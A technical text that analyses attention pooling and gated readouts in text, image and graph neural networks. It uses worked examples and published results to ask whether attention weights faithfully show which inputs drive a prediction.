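When the classifier f is nonlinear, the gradient ∇f(z) takes the place of w. This gradient depends on the pooled vector z, so the same hidden vector can count for a class in one graph and against it in another. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes to z, and removing a node that holds half of the weight is a large change. The effect of removing a node is still well defined, but finding it requires running the classifier again without that node.

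A sigmoid that turns a linear classifier's output s into a probability complicates the analysis less. It preserves order, so the analysis can use s instead of the probability. However, the contributions do not add up to the probability, and the same change in s moves a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 1.

### How training links weights to class scores

Node 3 has both a large weight and a zero class score, but one example does not show how often training produces this combination. Sun and Lu argue that, under favourable conditions, training tends to give high raw scores to words with strong class scores.

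Their main model divides the raw score by a fixed number λ, so aᵢ = hᵢ · c/λ, where hᵢ is the word's own trained vector. They call a word positive if it occurs often but only in positive texts, negative if it occurs often but only in negative texts, and neutral if it occurs evenly in both.

Let y be 1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. Training adjusts the parameters to increase ys, which raises the class scores of words that occur only in positive texts, such as "excellent" in this illustration, and lowers those of words that occur only in negative texts, such as "awful". Positive texts push the class score of a neutral word such as "film" up and negative texts push it down, so the changes roughly cancel.

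These class scores then affect the raw scores. Raising a word's raw score aᵢ changes ys at the rate αᵢy(sᵢ − s). In a positive text, "excellent" has a class score above the text's average, so more weight on it improves the prediction. In a negative text, "awful" has a class score below the average and y is −1, so more weight on it also improves the prediction. Both words tend to gain high raw scores, even though their class scores have opposite signs.

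Sun and Lu treat the effect on neutral words as close to zero. Under the formula, the effect is slightly negative when the model already classifies the text correctly, because adding weight to a word with a class score of zero moves the output towards zero. This would widen the gap between neutral words and the others.

In the three-node example, if the correct label is positive, training would raise node 1's raw score and lower node 3's. The size of each change is also proportional to 1 − σ(ys), where σ is the sigmoid. This factor is 0.35 at the current output of 0.616 and would be less than 0.01 at an output of 5. Once the network is confident and correct, the weights almost stop changing, so a node that contributes nothing to the prediction can keep a large weight.

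### Proofs and tests of the training argument

Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, proved a version of this result for artificial sentences with one topic word and many irrelevant words each. With a fixed linear classifier, training brings the loss close to zero and concentrates attention on the topic word. As the topic word's raw score and the length of its vector grow, each speeds up the other's growth. This relationship holds for any classifier, but the proof that training concentrates attention on the topic word covers only fixed linear ones.

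In their experiments, a classifier with an extra nonlinear layer also reached 100% accuracy on the artificial data, but the topic words had lower raw scores. The team attributes this to the classifier's greater flexibility, which lets it fit more of the data itself and leaves a weaker training signal for the attention layer.

In experiments on real film reviews, the weights also depended on how often a word occurred. "Best" appeared in 128 training examples, of which 103 were positive, while "powerful" appeared in 36, all positive. At first the raw score of "best" grew faster because the word was more common. Later it fell, while the score of "powerful" rose. Stopping the training early would therefore have favoured the common word over the one more closely tied to the label.

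*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies almost the same model as Sun and Lu. After one training step, each word's class score reflects how much more often the word occurs in positive than in negative texts. The paper's proof about the trained context vector assumes that each text contains exactly one word tied to its label and that all other words are perfectly balanced. Under these assumptions, if the context vector's direction converges, the label word gets the top raw score in every text, though irrelevant words can tie with it unless a further condition holds.

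Tests on IMDB and Yelp reviews, which do not satisfy these assumptions, showed a similar pattern. Class scores rose steadily from words typical of negative reviews to words typical of positive ones. Raw scores were high at both ends and low in the middle, so they reflected how strongly a word was linked to a label but not which label it was.

A high class score does not guarantee a high weight. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023) kept the classifier fixed and trained only the context vector. This vector can grow without limit during training, so the softmax approaches an all-or-nothing choice. The chosen item only needs a better class score for the correct label than the items closest to it in raw score. An item with a raw score below theirs can have an even better class score and still end up with almost no weight.

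Training can also start in the wrong direction. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (2025) derives the context vector after two training steps and finds that, in some problem settings, it points away from the signal that marks the relevant items. Lu and colleagues saw a milder effect, in which a topic word's raw score fell at first and later recovered.

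### The scaling factor and the product of c and w

In Sun and Lu's main model, the same word vector determines the class score through w and the raw score through c. Training moves the vector along both w and c, and either movement can change both scores. Leaving out a common factor and a smaller term that comes from changes in c itself, a word's raw score changes at the rate

(c · w)π/λ + (c · c)ρ/λ²

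Here π and ρ are sums over every occurrence of the word in the training texts. Each occurrence counts in proportion to its attention weight and to how far the model is from a confident correct prediction. In π, each term has the sign of the label, so π is positive for positive words and negative for negative words. In ρ, each term is also multiplied by sᵢ − s, which makes ρ positive for both kinds of word.

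The ρ term is desirable because it raises the raw scores of all words tied to a label. The π term raises the scores of one class's words and lowers those of the other's, unless c · w is zero. Increasing λ from 10 to 100 makes this unwanted term ten times larger relative to the ρ term. Positive and negative words can then end up with raw scores of opposite signs, with neutral words in between.

Making λ very small causes a different problem. The rate of change of a word's class score contains the term (c · w)ρ/λ, which pushes positive and negative words in the same direction, and so pushes one of the two groups away from its correct class scores. A small λ also makes the softmax weights extreme. With λ at 0.001, a difference of 0.01 between two words in h · c becomes a difference of 10 in their raw scores, so one word gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other.

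Lu and colleagues gave each word two vectors, one for the weighted sum and one for the raw score, so their equations have no c · w term. The attention pooling described so far uses the same hidden vector for both, as does Sun and Lu's model.

### Good accuracy with uninformative weights

Sun and Lu trained their model with different values of λ on four balanced datasets: film review sentences (SST), full film reviews (IMDB), and two sets of newsgroup posts, one with two topics and one with three. The table shows the percentage of test texts the model classified correctly.

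| λ | SST | IMDB | Two newsgroup topics | Three newsgroup topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 31.8 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 79.5 | 88.4 | 85.4 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 89.2 | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.9 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 89.3 | 92.8 | 94.5 |

At 0.001 the model does little better than guessing. From 10 upwards accuracy hardly changes, except for a modest fall on SST. At 10,000 the weights are nearly equal, so the layer computes something close to a plain mean. Accuracy on IMDB is 89.3% at that setting, compared with 89.2% at 10.

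The weights change much more than the accuracy does. At λ = 10 on SST, positive and negative words generally had higher raw scores than neutral words, as the analysis predicts. At λ = 100, positive words had the lowest raw scores of the three groups. Someone who read the scores as importance would have concluded that positive words mattered least.

The model remains accurate because its predictions depend mostly on the class scores. At λ = 100, the raw attention scores on SST lay roughly between −0.05 and 0.10, so no word could get much more than about 1.2 times the weight of another, and the output was close to the words' average class score. The class scores still had the correct signs, and their range was about twice as wide as at λ = 10.

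Sun and Lu also added a penalty during training to keep c · w small. Positive and negative words then generally had higher raw scores than neutral ones even when λ was large, which supports their account of the cause. Accuracy did not improve significantly, so a developer who chooses between models by accuracy alone has no reason to prefer the one with informative weights.

Even at λ = 10, a word's weight in a single text could mislead. One test text contained only the words "is this progress". All three had negative raw scores, but "progress" had the least negative one, so it got the largest weight even though it is a neutral word.

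### From words to nodes

The mathematical argument assumes that the dataset is balanced and symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels and making a matching exchange of words would give the same collection of texts. It also assumes that every word belongs to one of the three types. Real data contain many words that fall between these types, and Sun and Lu left them out when they examined the trained scores. For example, they counted a word as positive only if it occurred more than five times in positive texts and more than three times as often there as in negative ones.

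The main analysis also leaves out the recurrent network that would mix information between words. Adding one changed the results for small λ. On IMDB at λ = 0.001, accuracy rose from 55.5% to 87.7%, probably because the vector of the word that got nearly all the weight now contained information from the other words. Attention with tanh, which Nikolentzos and colleagues used on word graphs, gave similar patterns of raw scores and class scores on SST at λ = 10.

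Sun and Lu tested only text, so applying their training argument to graphs is an inference. The formulas for a node's contribution and for removing it from the pooling step apply directly to graphs, and class activation mapping, an attribution method used on molecules, is based on the same class score. It is less certain that training gives high raw scores to the nodes tied to a label. Training can change one word's vector without changing the others, but all nodes share the parameters of the graph layers, so a change that helps one kind of atom also alters the vectors of the rest.

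When a model has graph layers, removing a node from the pooling step also has a different effect from removing it from the graph. In ethanol after one graph layer, the end carbon, middle carbon and oxygen have the vectors (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). With the same scoring function and w as in the three-node example, the oxygen's class score is 0 and the output is 0.91. Removing the oxygen only from the pooling step raises the output by 0.41, to 1.32, because the middle carbon's vector still contains the oxygen's features. Removing it before the graph layer runs gives both carbons the vector (2, 0) and raises the output by 1.09, to 2. The pooling formula therefore accounts for well under half of the oxygen's effect.

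## Gated sums and queries computed from the graph

In the attention pooling described so far, the softmax makes the node weights in each graph sum to 1, and the context vector is the same for every graph. Some readouts replace the softmax with gates, which weight each node separately. Others replace the context vector with a query computed from the graph, so that the whole graph can influence each node's score.

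### A sum with a sigmoid gate

Li, Zemel and colleagues (2015), in *Gated Graph Sequence Neural Networks*, proposed a readout without a softmax. Two small neural networks, here called G and F, each receive a node's hidden vector hᵢ together with its original features xᵢ. The vector for the whole graph is

z = tanh(Σᵢ σ(G(hᵢ, xᵢ)) ⊙ tanh(F(hᵢ, xᵢ)))

F produces the vector that the node adds to the sum. The sigmoid σ turns the output of G into gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, so a gate near 0 nearly removes a coordinate and a gate near 1 leaves it almost unchanged. Li and colleagues describe the gates as soft attention that picks out the nodes relevant to the task. They also allow a version without the tanh functions.

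Each node has one gate per coordinate rather than a single weight. A node with gates of (0.9, 0.1), for instance, passes on most of its first coordinate and little of its second. Colouring a molecule by importance requires reducing these gates to one number per atom, for example by averaging them, which discards the difference between the coordinates.

The software library DGL contains a layer based on this readout, but with a different formula. The documentation of DGL's *GlobalAttentionPooling* cites the 2015 paper and gives

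z = Σᵢ softmax(G(hᵢ)) F(hᵢ)

Here G returns one number per node, and the softmax runs over the nodes of one graph. This is ordinary attention pooling with a free choice of scoring function. In the documentation's example, the first coordinates of three nodes are about 0.895, 0.814 and 0.520. The untrained layer returns 0.741, which is close to their mean of 0.743 and far from their sum of 2.228. A researcher who uses this layer and cites the paper has therefore used an average where the paper uses a sum.

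### Copying every node

We can see what normalisation loses by adding an exact copy of each of the three nodes in the earlier example, which have hidden vectors (2, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). To keep the comparison simple, the gated sum here uses a single gate σ(aᵢ) per node, computed from the same raw score as the softmax weight, and leaves out F and the tanh functions around it.

| Node | Raw score | Softmax weight | Softmax weight after copying | Gate, before and after |
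|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.928 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.762 | 0.114 | 0.057 | 0.682 |
| 3 | 2.285 | 0.521 | 0.261 | 0.908 |

Duplicating every node halves each softmax weight, but each vector now appears twice in the weighted sum, so the result is still (1.251, 0.635). Each gate stays the same, so the gated sum doubles from (2.654, 1.589) to (5.307, 3.179).

The outer tanh in Li and colleagues' formula would hide most of this change, since the first coordinate would be 0.990 before copying and 0.99995 after. The result doubles exactly only in the version without the outer tanh.

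Cyclohexane and cyclododecane differ in just this way. Cyclohexane is a ring of six carbons, each with two hydrogens, and cyclododecane is a ring of twelve. Every carbon in both rings has the same surroundings, so graph layers give them all the same hidden vector, unless the atom features include the size of the ring. Softmax pooling with a fixed context vector then returns the same vector for both molecules, and the network must predict the same value for both. If the target is molecular mass, at least one prediction must be wrong, because cyclododecane has twice the mass of cyclohexane.

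For most molecules, the mean of the node features keeps only a little information about size. Suppose each carbon in a straight chain starts with the single feature 1, and one graph layer adds the neighbours' features to its own. The two end atoms then have the value 2 and the others 3. The mean is 2.8 for a chain of ten carbons and 2.9 for a chain of twenty, while the sum rises from 28 to 58. A classifier could in principle work out the length from the mean, but the differences shrink as the chains grow.

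A molecule's internal energy, enthalpy and free energy behave much like its mass. Buterez, Janet and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Readouts*, note that these properties increase almost linearly with the number of atoms, which makes a plain sum a good fit. They contrast them with the energies of the highest occupied and lowest unoccupied electron orbitals, which tend to be localised, so a single atom can change them completely or have no effect. For these orbital energies, a sum over many irrelevant atoms may obscure the few that matter, so selective weights are more useful.

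### Reading a gate and reading a share

Softmax weights always add up to 1, so even if no atom in a molecule is relevant, some atom still gets the largest weight. Gates have no fixed total, so they can all be close to 0 or all close to 1. If every gate is 1, the readout is the sum of the vectors, just as softmax pooling gives their mean when all the raw scores are equal.

From the same raw scores, node 3 gets 4.6 times the softmax weight of node 2 but a gate only 1.3 times as large, because the sigmoid flattens out as scores rise. Gates and weights rank the nodes in the same order here, but node 2 would look nearly irrelevant on a heat map of the weights and quite important on a heat map of the gates.

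The absolute size of a gate isn't meaningful by itself. If G halved all the gates and F doubled all the vectors, the sum inside the outer tanh would be the same. A gate of 0.45 in one trained network can therefore have the same effect as a gate of 0.9 in another.

Gates make it easier to calculate how removing a node from the readout changes the output. With a single gate gᵢ per node, no outer tanh and a linear classifier, the output is Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ, where sᵢ is the node's class score. Removing node i subtracts gᵢsᵢ, because no other gate changes. With the earlier classifier w = (1, −1), node 3 has a class score of 0, so removing it leaves the output at 1.064. Under softmax pooling, removing the same node raised the output from 0.616 to 1.287. A node with a large gate can still contribute nothing if its class score is 0, so interpreting a gate also requires the class score.

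### A gate inside the scoring function

The term "gated attention" often refers to a design that keeps the softmax. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018) developed it in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* for collections of images called bags. Each bag has one label, such as "contains cancer cells", but the images in it, called instances, have no labels of their own. A bag is positive if at least one of its instances is.

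Their plain version uses the Hierarchical Attention Network's formula without the bias term. The gated version multiplies the tanh branch by a sigmoid branch before taking the dot product with the context vector:

aᵢ = c · (tanh(Vhᵢ) ⊙ σ(Uhᵢ))

V and U are trained matrices. Ilse and colleagues added the sigmoid branch because tanh is almost linear between −1 and 1. If the inputs to tanh stay in that range, the raw score is close to a linear function of the hidden vector, so changing one coordinate has nearly the same effect on the score whatever the other coordinates are.

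The gate lets one coordinate control the effect of another. Suppose the tanh branch reads only the first coordinate of a hidden vector, the sigmoid branch reads only the second, and c is 1. The vector (0.5, 2) scores 0.41 and (0.5, −2) scores 0.06, so lowering the second coordinate reduces the score. For (−0.5, 2) and (−0.5, −2) the scores are −0.41 and −0.06, so the same change increases it. In a linear score, this change would have the same effect whatever the first coordinate was. A tanh layer with larger inputs and enough coordinates can also represent such combinations, but the gate produces them directly by multiplying the two branches.

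The sigmoid here affects only the raw score. The softmax then normalizes the scores, so the weights still sum to 1 and duplicating every instance leaves the pooled vector unchanged. Ilse and colleagues required the weights to sum to 1 so that the pooling would not depend on the size of the bag.

The table gives the percentage of images that each pooling method classified correctly in two small sets of microscope images, 58 of breast tissue and 100 of colon tissue. Each image was divided into patches.

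| Pooling of patch vectors | Breast cancer | Colon cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 60.7 | 82.4 |
| Mean | 74.1 | 86.0 |
| Attention | 74.5 | 90.4 |
| Gated attention | 75.5 | 89.8 |

Attention clearly helped on the colon images. On the breast images, the mean and the two attention methods differed by less than the uncertainty of the averages, about 2 points. Adding the gate raised the score by one point on one dataset and lowered it by 0.6 on the other, so these results give little reason to prefer the gated version. Scores with and without the gate were also within about 1.2 points of each other on five older benchmarks. Two of those benchmarks concern molecules, but each instance is a possible three-dimensional shape of one molecule rather than an atom.

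### Weights as a proxy for instance labels

Ilse and colleagues hoped that the weights would also show which instances made a bag positive. An older approach classifies each instance separately and then combines the scores, but these scores tend to be inaccurate because there are no instance labels to train on. Pooling the vectors first and classifying the result usually gives better predictions for the bag, but no instance scores. Attention pooling takes this second approach and also gives each instance a weight. The team reasoned that the positive instances in a positive bag should ideally get the high weights, so the weights can serve as a proxy for the missing scores.

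Their examples support this. In one test, a bag of handwritten digits was labeled positive if it contained a 9. In a bag of 13 digits, the trained network gave high weights to all the nines. On a colon image, the heavily weighted patches largely matched the epithelial cells that specialists had marked, although training had used only one label per image.

The reasoning applies only to positive bags. In a bag of ten digits without a 9, the weights still average 0.1, and the digit with the largest weight is as negative as the rest. Chraki and colleagues' digit experiment showed that the weights also don't indicate evidence against a label.

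### AttentiveFP: a query from the molecule

A fixed context vector applies the same standard to every molecule. AttentiveFP, a network for predicting molecular properties, instead uses a vector for the current molecule as the query (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Pushing the Boundaries of Molecular Representation for Drug Discovery*). The design remains in use, and *Predicting S1 TDDFT Energies from ZINDO Calculations Using Message-Passing ΔML* describes it as still highly competitive on recent molecular benchmarks.

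The readout treats the molecule as an extra node, or supernode, connected to every atom. The idea is older than attention pooling: Li and colleagues describe an earlier graph network that used a dummy "super node" to classify whole graphs. In the code of DGL's *Readout for AttentiveFP*, the supernode's vector z starts as the plain sum of the atoms' hidden vectors. One round then updates it in four steps:

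1. For each atom, the layer joins z, with negative numbers set to zero, to the atom's hidden vector hᵢ. A trained linear function followed by LeakyReLU turns the result into a raw score.
2. A softmax over the atoms turns the raw scores into attention weights.
3. A trained matrix transforms each hidden vector, and the layer takes the weighted sum of the results.
4. A gated recurrent unit combines this sum, after a nonlinear function, with the old z to produce the new z.

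The next round repeats these steps with the new z and its own trained parameters. The code runs two rounds by default, and *Could graph neural networks learn better molecular representation for drug discovery?* tried between one and five during tuning. Each round produces its own set of atom weights, so getting one weight per atom requires choosing a round or combining the weights across rounds.

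AttentiveFP can distinguish cyclohexane from cyclododecane because z starts as a sum. Cyclododecane has two copies of every atom in cyclohexane, so its first z is twice as large. The recurrent unit can carry this difference forward even though the softmax in the second step produces an average.

The query has less influence on the weights than the design suggests. The raw score in the first step has the form

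aᵢ = LeakyReLU(p · ReLU(z) + q · hᵢ + b)

where p, q and b are trained. Because z adds the same term for every atom, it can't change which atom ranks highest within a round, a limitation that Brody and Alon also found in the Graph Attention Network. The ranking depends only on q · hᵢ, so q acts much like a fixed context vector.

The query can still change how uneven the weights are. For ethanol after one graph layer, with vectors (2, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1), let q be (−1, 2) and b be 0. The atoms' own terms are then −2, 0 and 1. The following table shows the atoms' weights for three values of the shared term p · ReLU(z), assuming LeakyReLU multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, the default in PyTorch, which the code uses.

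| Shared term | End carbon | Middle carbon | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 |
| 0 | 0.209 | 0.213 | 0.579 |
| −3 | 0.328 | 0.334 | 0.338 |

When the shared term is 3, all the scores are positive and the softmax cancels the term, so raising it further would not change the weights. When it is −3, all the scores are negative and LeakyReLU shrinks the differences between them, so the weights become almost equal.

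### What researchers read from the atom weights

Xiong and colleagues report that what AttentiveFP learns is interpretable. According to their abstract, visualising its features suggests that it learns interactions between distant parts of a molecule from the task alone. ShanghaiTech University's *AI Molecular Representation Method Gives Chemical Insights from Drug Discovery Data* (2019) lists chemical environment and aromaticity among what the model learns. In an aromatic ring, electrons are shared around the whole ring, so an atom's own features may not reveal aromaticity.

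Later users have gone further in interpreting the weights. In *Deep learning of tautomer stability from crystallographic proton positions*, Pan, Han and colleagues (2026) describe the model as inherently interpretable because its attention weights highlight the substructures relevant to the task. In *A multitask GNN-based interpretable model for discovery of selective JAK inhibitors*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2022) trained AttentiveFP to predict how strongly compounds inhibit four related enzymes. They coloured the atoms by weight, took a darker colour to mean a greater impact on the target, and regarded the high-scoring atoms as crucial for selectivity (inhibiting one enzyme more than the others).

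That last inference doesn't follow from attention weights. Wang and colleagues' formula for the atom weights is edge attention, a softmax over an atom's neighbours, although their text also says they obtained the weights by propagating gradients backwards. Their model uses the same hidden layers for all four enzymes and separates them only at the output. A molecule therefore has the same attention weights for all four predictions, so these weights can't show why the predictions differ.

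*A self-attention based message passing neural network for predicting molecular lipophilicity* subtracts the molecule's average weight from each atom's weight in a similar model, and uses the difference to infer which parts increase the property and which decrease it. But an irrelevant atom can also have a below-average weight. In the three-node example, node 3's weight is furthest above the average of 0.333, yet its contribution is 0.

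Turning the weights into colours can also exaggerate small differences. *Enhancing Model Learning and Interpretation Using Multiple Molecular Graph Representations* (2023) takes atom weights from the links to a supernode and rescales them within each molecule to run from 0 to 1. Ilse and colleagues rescaled their heat maps in the same way. In the last row of the ethanol table, this would turn the nearly equal weights 0.328, 0.334 and 0.338 into 0, 0.66 and 1. The oxygen would appear in the strongest colour and the end carbon in none, although the layer computes something very close to a mean.

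Even a correct ranking of atoms doesn't show how many of them matter. *Building explainable graph neural network by sparse learning* (2023) points out that a cutoff is easy to choose when the task is to detect aromatic atoms. Choosing one is hard when the task is to predict binding to a protein, because nobody knows before the experiment how many parts of the molecule are involved.

### A query for brain networks

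Kim, Ye and Kim (2021), in *Learning Dynamic Graph Representation of Brain Connectome with Spatio-Temporal Attention*, also compute the query from the graph, but combine it with gates. Their nodes are brain regions, and an edge links two regions whose activity in a brain scan is strongly correlated. They argue that scores based on a trained vector or on local structure may not suit tasks that depend on the whole graph.

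Their first readout computes the mean m of the hidden vectors and gives each region the gate

gᵢ = σ((W₁m) · (W₂hᵢ) / √D)

where W₁ and W₂ are trained matrices and D is the number of coordinates. Because the query W₁m multiplies the node's vector instead of being added to it, it can change the ranking. With W₂ as the identity matrix, a query of (1, 0) ranks the vector (2, 0) above (0, 1), and a query of (0, 1) reverses the order. The gates need not sum to 1. If someone copied every node, the mean and the gates would stay the same and the weighted sum would double.

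The second readout passes the mean through a small network that outputs one gate per brain region. A region's own vector affects its gate only through the mean. This method requires every graph to have the same nodes in the same order, which is true of these brain scans but not of molecules.

Kim and colleagues report that the attention patterns reproduce findings from earlier brain-imaging studies, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful.

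### Learned readouts compared with sum, mean and maximum

Buterez and colleagues ran the largest comparison of readouts discussed here, using 39 datasets and five types of graph layer. Their learned readouts are more elaborate than attention pooling with one context vector. In one, the Set Transformer, nodes exchange information through attention before a trained vector serves as the query for pooling. Another concatenates all the hidden vectors, pads the result with zeros to a fixed length, and feeds it to an ordinary neural network.

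For each combination of dataset and graph layer, one team compared the best learned readout with the best of sum, mean and maximum. The learned readout did better in 36 of 45 combinations where the target was a number, and in 93 of 147 where it was a class. When it did worse on numerical targets, the drop was below 5%. For classification, the largest drop was 21%.

The number of attention heads, each with its own set of weights, made a large difference. On QM9, a collection of small molecules with computed properties, a small Set Transformer used with one common type of graph layer reached an R² of 0.20 with one head and 0.35 with eight, where 1 would be perfect prediction. One set of weights per graph may therefore be too few for some tasks, although Nikolentzos and colleagues saw no convincing benefit from extra context vectors on word graphs.

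The output of the readout that places node vectors end to end can depend on the order of the nodes. Buterez and colleagues justify this by noting that chemistry software usually lists a molecule's atoms in a standard order. When they shuffled the atoms of 50 QM9 molecules, the readout's errors grew sharply for some properties, including internal energy, enthalpy and free energy. The errors were much smaller when they used only the alternative orders that a common chemical notation can produce.

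This comparison did not include a gated sum or softmax pooling with a single context vector, so it shows that readouts with trained parameters can help, but not that attention weights are the reason. On one dataset of enzymes, an end-to-end readout with 130,000 parameters and no attention beat a Set Transformer with 365,000 parameters.

The most striking gains come from three AstraZeneca datasets of one to two million molecules each. With one model, learned readouts raised R² from 0.33 to 0.78, from 0.07 to 0.64 and from 0.06 to 0.52. But the team measured R² on the same molecules it used for training, which were all the molecules available. The figures therefore measure how well the networks fit their training data, and a network with a better fit may not predict new molecules any better.

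## Attention over relation types and over layers

The readouts described so far weight nodes. Attention can also weight whole sets of hidden vectors, such as those a network computes from different relation types or after different numbers of graph layers. Sun and colleagues call this inter-layer attention, as opposed to the edge attention inside a layer. The networks below label individual nodes, so the weighted sum gives one vector per node rather than one per graph.

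### Node types and meta-paths

A heterogeneous graph has more than one type of node or edge. A bibliography, for example, contains authors, papers and conferences, with edges from authors to their papers and from papers to the conferences that published them. Two authors can be connected only through other nodes, by several kinds of route. A meta-path is a kind of route defined by the sequence of types along it. Author–paper–author (APA) connects co-authors, and author–paper–conference–paper–author (APCPA) connects people who have published at the same conference.

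Suppose Ana and Ben wrote a paper together, and Carla published a different paper at the same conference. Ben is Ana's only co-author, so her neighbours under APA are Ben and Ana herself. The usual definition counts a node as its own neighbour. Under APCPA, her neighbours are Ana, Ben and Carla. Co-authors are always neighbours under APCPA too, because the path can go from their joint paper to its conference and back, so the two meta-paths carry overlapping information.

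### One weight per meta-path

*Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2019) proposed a model, HAN, that uses attention twice. (The Hierarchical Attention Network for text has the same abbreviation.) The model first applies edge attention separately to each meta-path m, computing a vector zᵢₘ for node i from its neighbours under that meta-path.

The second step combines these vectors. It uses the context-vector formula of the text model, with a trained vector q as the context vector, but averages the scores over all N nodes:

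aₘ = (1/N) Σᵢ q · tanh(Wzᵢₘ + b)

A softmax over the meta-paths turns these averages into weights βₘ, and node i's final vector is

zᵢ = Σₘ βₘzᵢₘ

All meta-paths share W, b and q, so their scores are comparable. Averaging the scores over nodes gives each meta-path a single weight βₘ for the whole dataset, so every node's final vector uses the same weights.

*Interpretable and Efficient Heterogeneous Graph Convolutional Network* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why this can be a poor fit for individual nodes. The task is to label papers by research area. For a paper at WWW, an interdisciplinary conference, the term "Web Search" reveals more about the paper's area than the conference does. For a paper at AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, that contains the term "Graph Algorithm", the conference is more informative.

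Suppose a dataset has eight AAAI papers and two WWW papers, and each paper's score, q · tanh(Wzᵢₘ + b), is 2 for the more informative meta-path and 0 for the other.

| | Shared conference | Shared term |
|---|---|---|
| Score of each AAAI-type paper | 2 | 0 |
| Score of each WWW-type paper | 0 | 2 |
| Average over the ten papers | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Weight used for all ten papers | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Weight from a WWW-type paper's own scores | 0.12 | 0.88 |

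The model gives the conference route a weight of 0.77 even for the WWW papers, whose own scores favour the term route. A dataset-level weight like this can't explain why the model gave one paper a particular label, because it is the same for papers with different labels. With a linear classifier, the contribution of meta-path m to node i's output is βₘ(w · zᵢₘ), and only the class score w · zᵢₘ differs between nodes.

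Yang and colleagues' own model computes weights for each node separately. In every layer, it averages a node's neighbours within each type, then uses attention to weight the types, so it can rely on terms for a WWW paper and on the conference for an AAAI paper. These input-level weights can at least differ when the predictions do.

A large βₘ also doesn't show that the links along the meta-path mattered, because each node is its own neighbour and its features enter through every meta-path. Wang and colleagues examined the edge attention for one data mining paper, using the meta-path that joins papers with a common author. The largest weight went to the paper itself, followed by two other data mining papers. This meta-path therefore partly supplied the paper's own keywords, which any other meta-path would also have supplied.

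### Checking the weights against each meta-path alone

Wang and colleagues checked the weights by running the model with one meta-path at a time and comparing each meta-path's result with its weight in the full model. They clustered the node vectors from each run and used normalised mutual information (NMI) to measure how well the clusters matched the true classes, where 100 is a perfect match.

On DBLP, a computer science bibliography, the task was to sort 4,057 authors into four research areas. The meta-paths were APA, APCPA and APTPA, which connects two authors whose papers share a term. APCPA performed best when used alone and received the largest weight. On ACM, a collection of 3,025 papers, the meta-path through a common author performed slightly better alone than the one through a common subject, and it received the larger weight. The team concluded that weight and performance are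 positively correlated.

The agreement covers only five meta-paths. With two meta-paths, a random ranking would be right half the time, and with three it would put the best one first a third of the time. The DBLP result also partly reflects how the data were labeled, because the team assigned authors to research areas by the conferences they had submitted to.

Giving every meta-path the same weight provides another comparison. It lowered NMI from 79.12 to 77.31 on DBLP, from 61.56 to 61.05 on ACM and from 10.87 to 10.31 on IMDB, a set of films to be sorted by genre. In the classification tests, equal weights were sometimes better. With 60% of the ACM training data, they reached a Macro-F1 of 90.00, against 89.51 for learned weights. (Macro-F1 averages over the classes a score that combines precision and recall, and 100 is again perfect.)

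Even perfect agreement would be weaker evidence than the effect of removing a meta-path from the trained model. The performance of a model with only one meta-path shows how much useful information that meta-path carries, not how much the full model relies on it. Suppose APA and APCPA both give an author a class score of 2. Each would do well alone, but removing either from the weighted sum and rescaling the other's weight to 1 leaves the output at 2, whatever the original weights were. Such redundancy is likely because co-authors and conference colleagues overlap. A meta-path that does badly alone may also supply information the others lack.

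### Different models, different weights

*GCN for HIN via Implicit Utilization of Attention and Meta-paths* (Jin, Yu and colleagues, 2020) compares learned and equal weights in two models. The second, MAGNN, also uses the nodes in the middle of each meta-path. The table gives the learned weights and the average Macro-F1. The film meta-paths connect films that share a director or an actor.

| Dataset and model | Learned weights | F1, learned | F1, equal |
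|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network | director 0.78, actor 0.22 | 57.67 | 58.93 |
| IMDB, MAGNN | director 0.57, actor 0.43 | 57.60 | 58.30 |
| DBLP, Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network | co-author 0.258, conference 0.736, term 0.006 | 92.69 | 92.47 |
| DBLP, MAGNN | co-author 0.022, conference 0.969, term 0.009 | 93.19 | 90.42 |

On IMDB, both models did worse with learned weights. Jin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because with learned weights the first model's held-out error fell at first and then rose sharply, while its training error kept falling. Wang and colleagues had mostly found that learned weights improved results on IMDB, by up to 2.8 points of Macro-F1, but they used a different classifier on the node vectors.

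On DBLP, the first model gave the term route a weight of only 0.006. Retraining with all three routes weighted at one third lowered the score by 0.22 points. As in Sun and Lu's text experiments, very different weights can produce nearly the same accuracy.

The weights also depend on the model. On the same data, co-authorship received about a quarter of the weight in one network and about a fiftieth in the other. *Higher-Order Attribute-Enhancing Heterogeneous Graph Neural Networks* (2021) describes a third model, which gave the term route more weight than the conference route on DBLP, and explains that a common subject is a better sign of similar research than a common conference. Wang and colleagues had explained the reverse ranking by the close link between researchers' fields and the conferences they submit to. Both explanations are plausible, so we can't use plausibility to judge whether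 either ranking is faithful.

### Overriding the weights

In *Is Meta-Path Attention an Explanation?*, Jiang, Ali and colleagues (2026) overrode the learned weights. They used two meta-paths per dataset and put all the weight on one, all on the other, or half on each. Putting all the weight on one meta-path removes the other from the sum.

On ACM and DBLP, using only the stronger meta-path worked nearly as well as using the learned weights, while using only the weaker one did much worse. On IMDB, in a variant that replaces the edge attention with a fixed averaging rule, the learned weights collapsed onto almost a single meta-path, even though weighting the meta-paths equally gave better results. Someone reading those weights would have dismissed a meta-path that could have improved the predictions.

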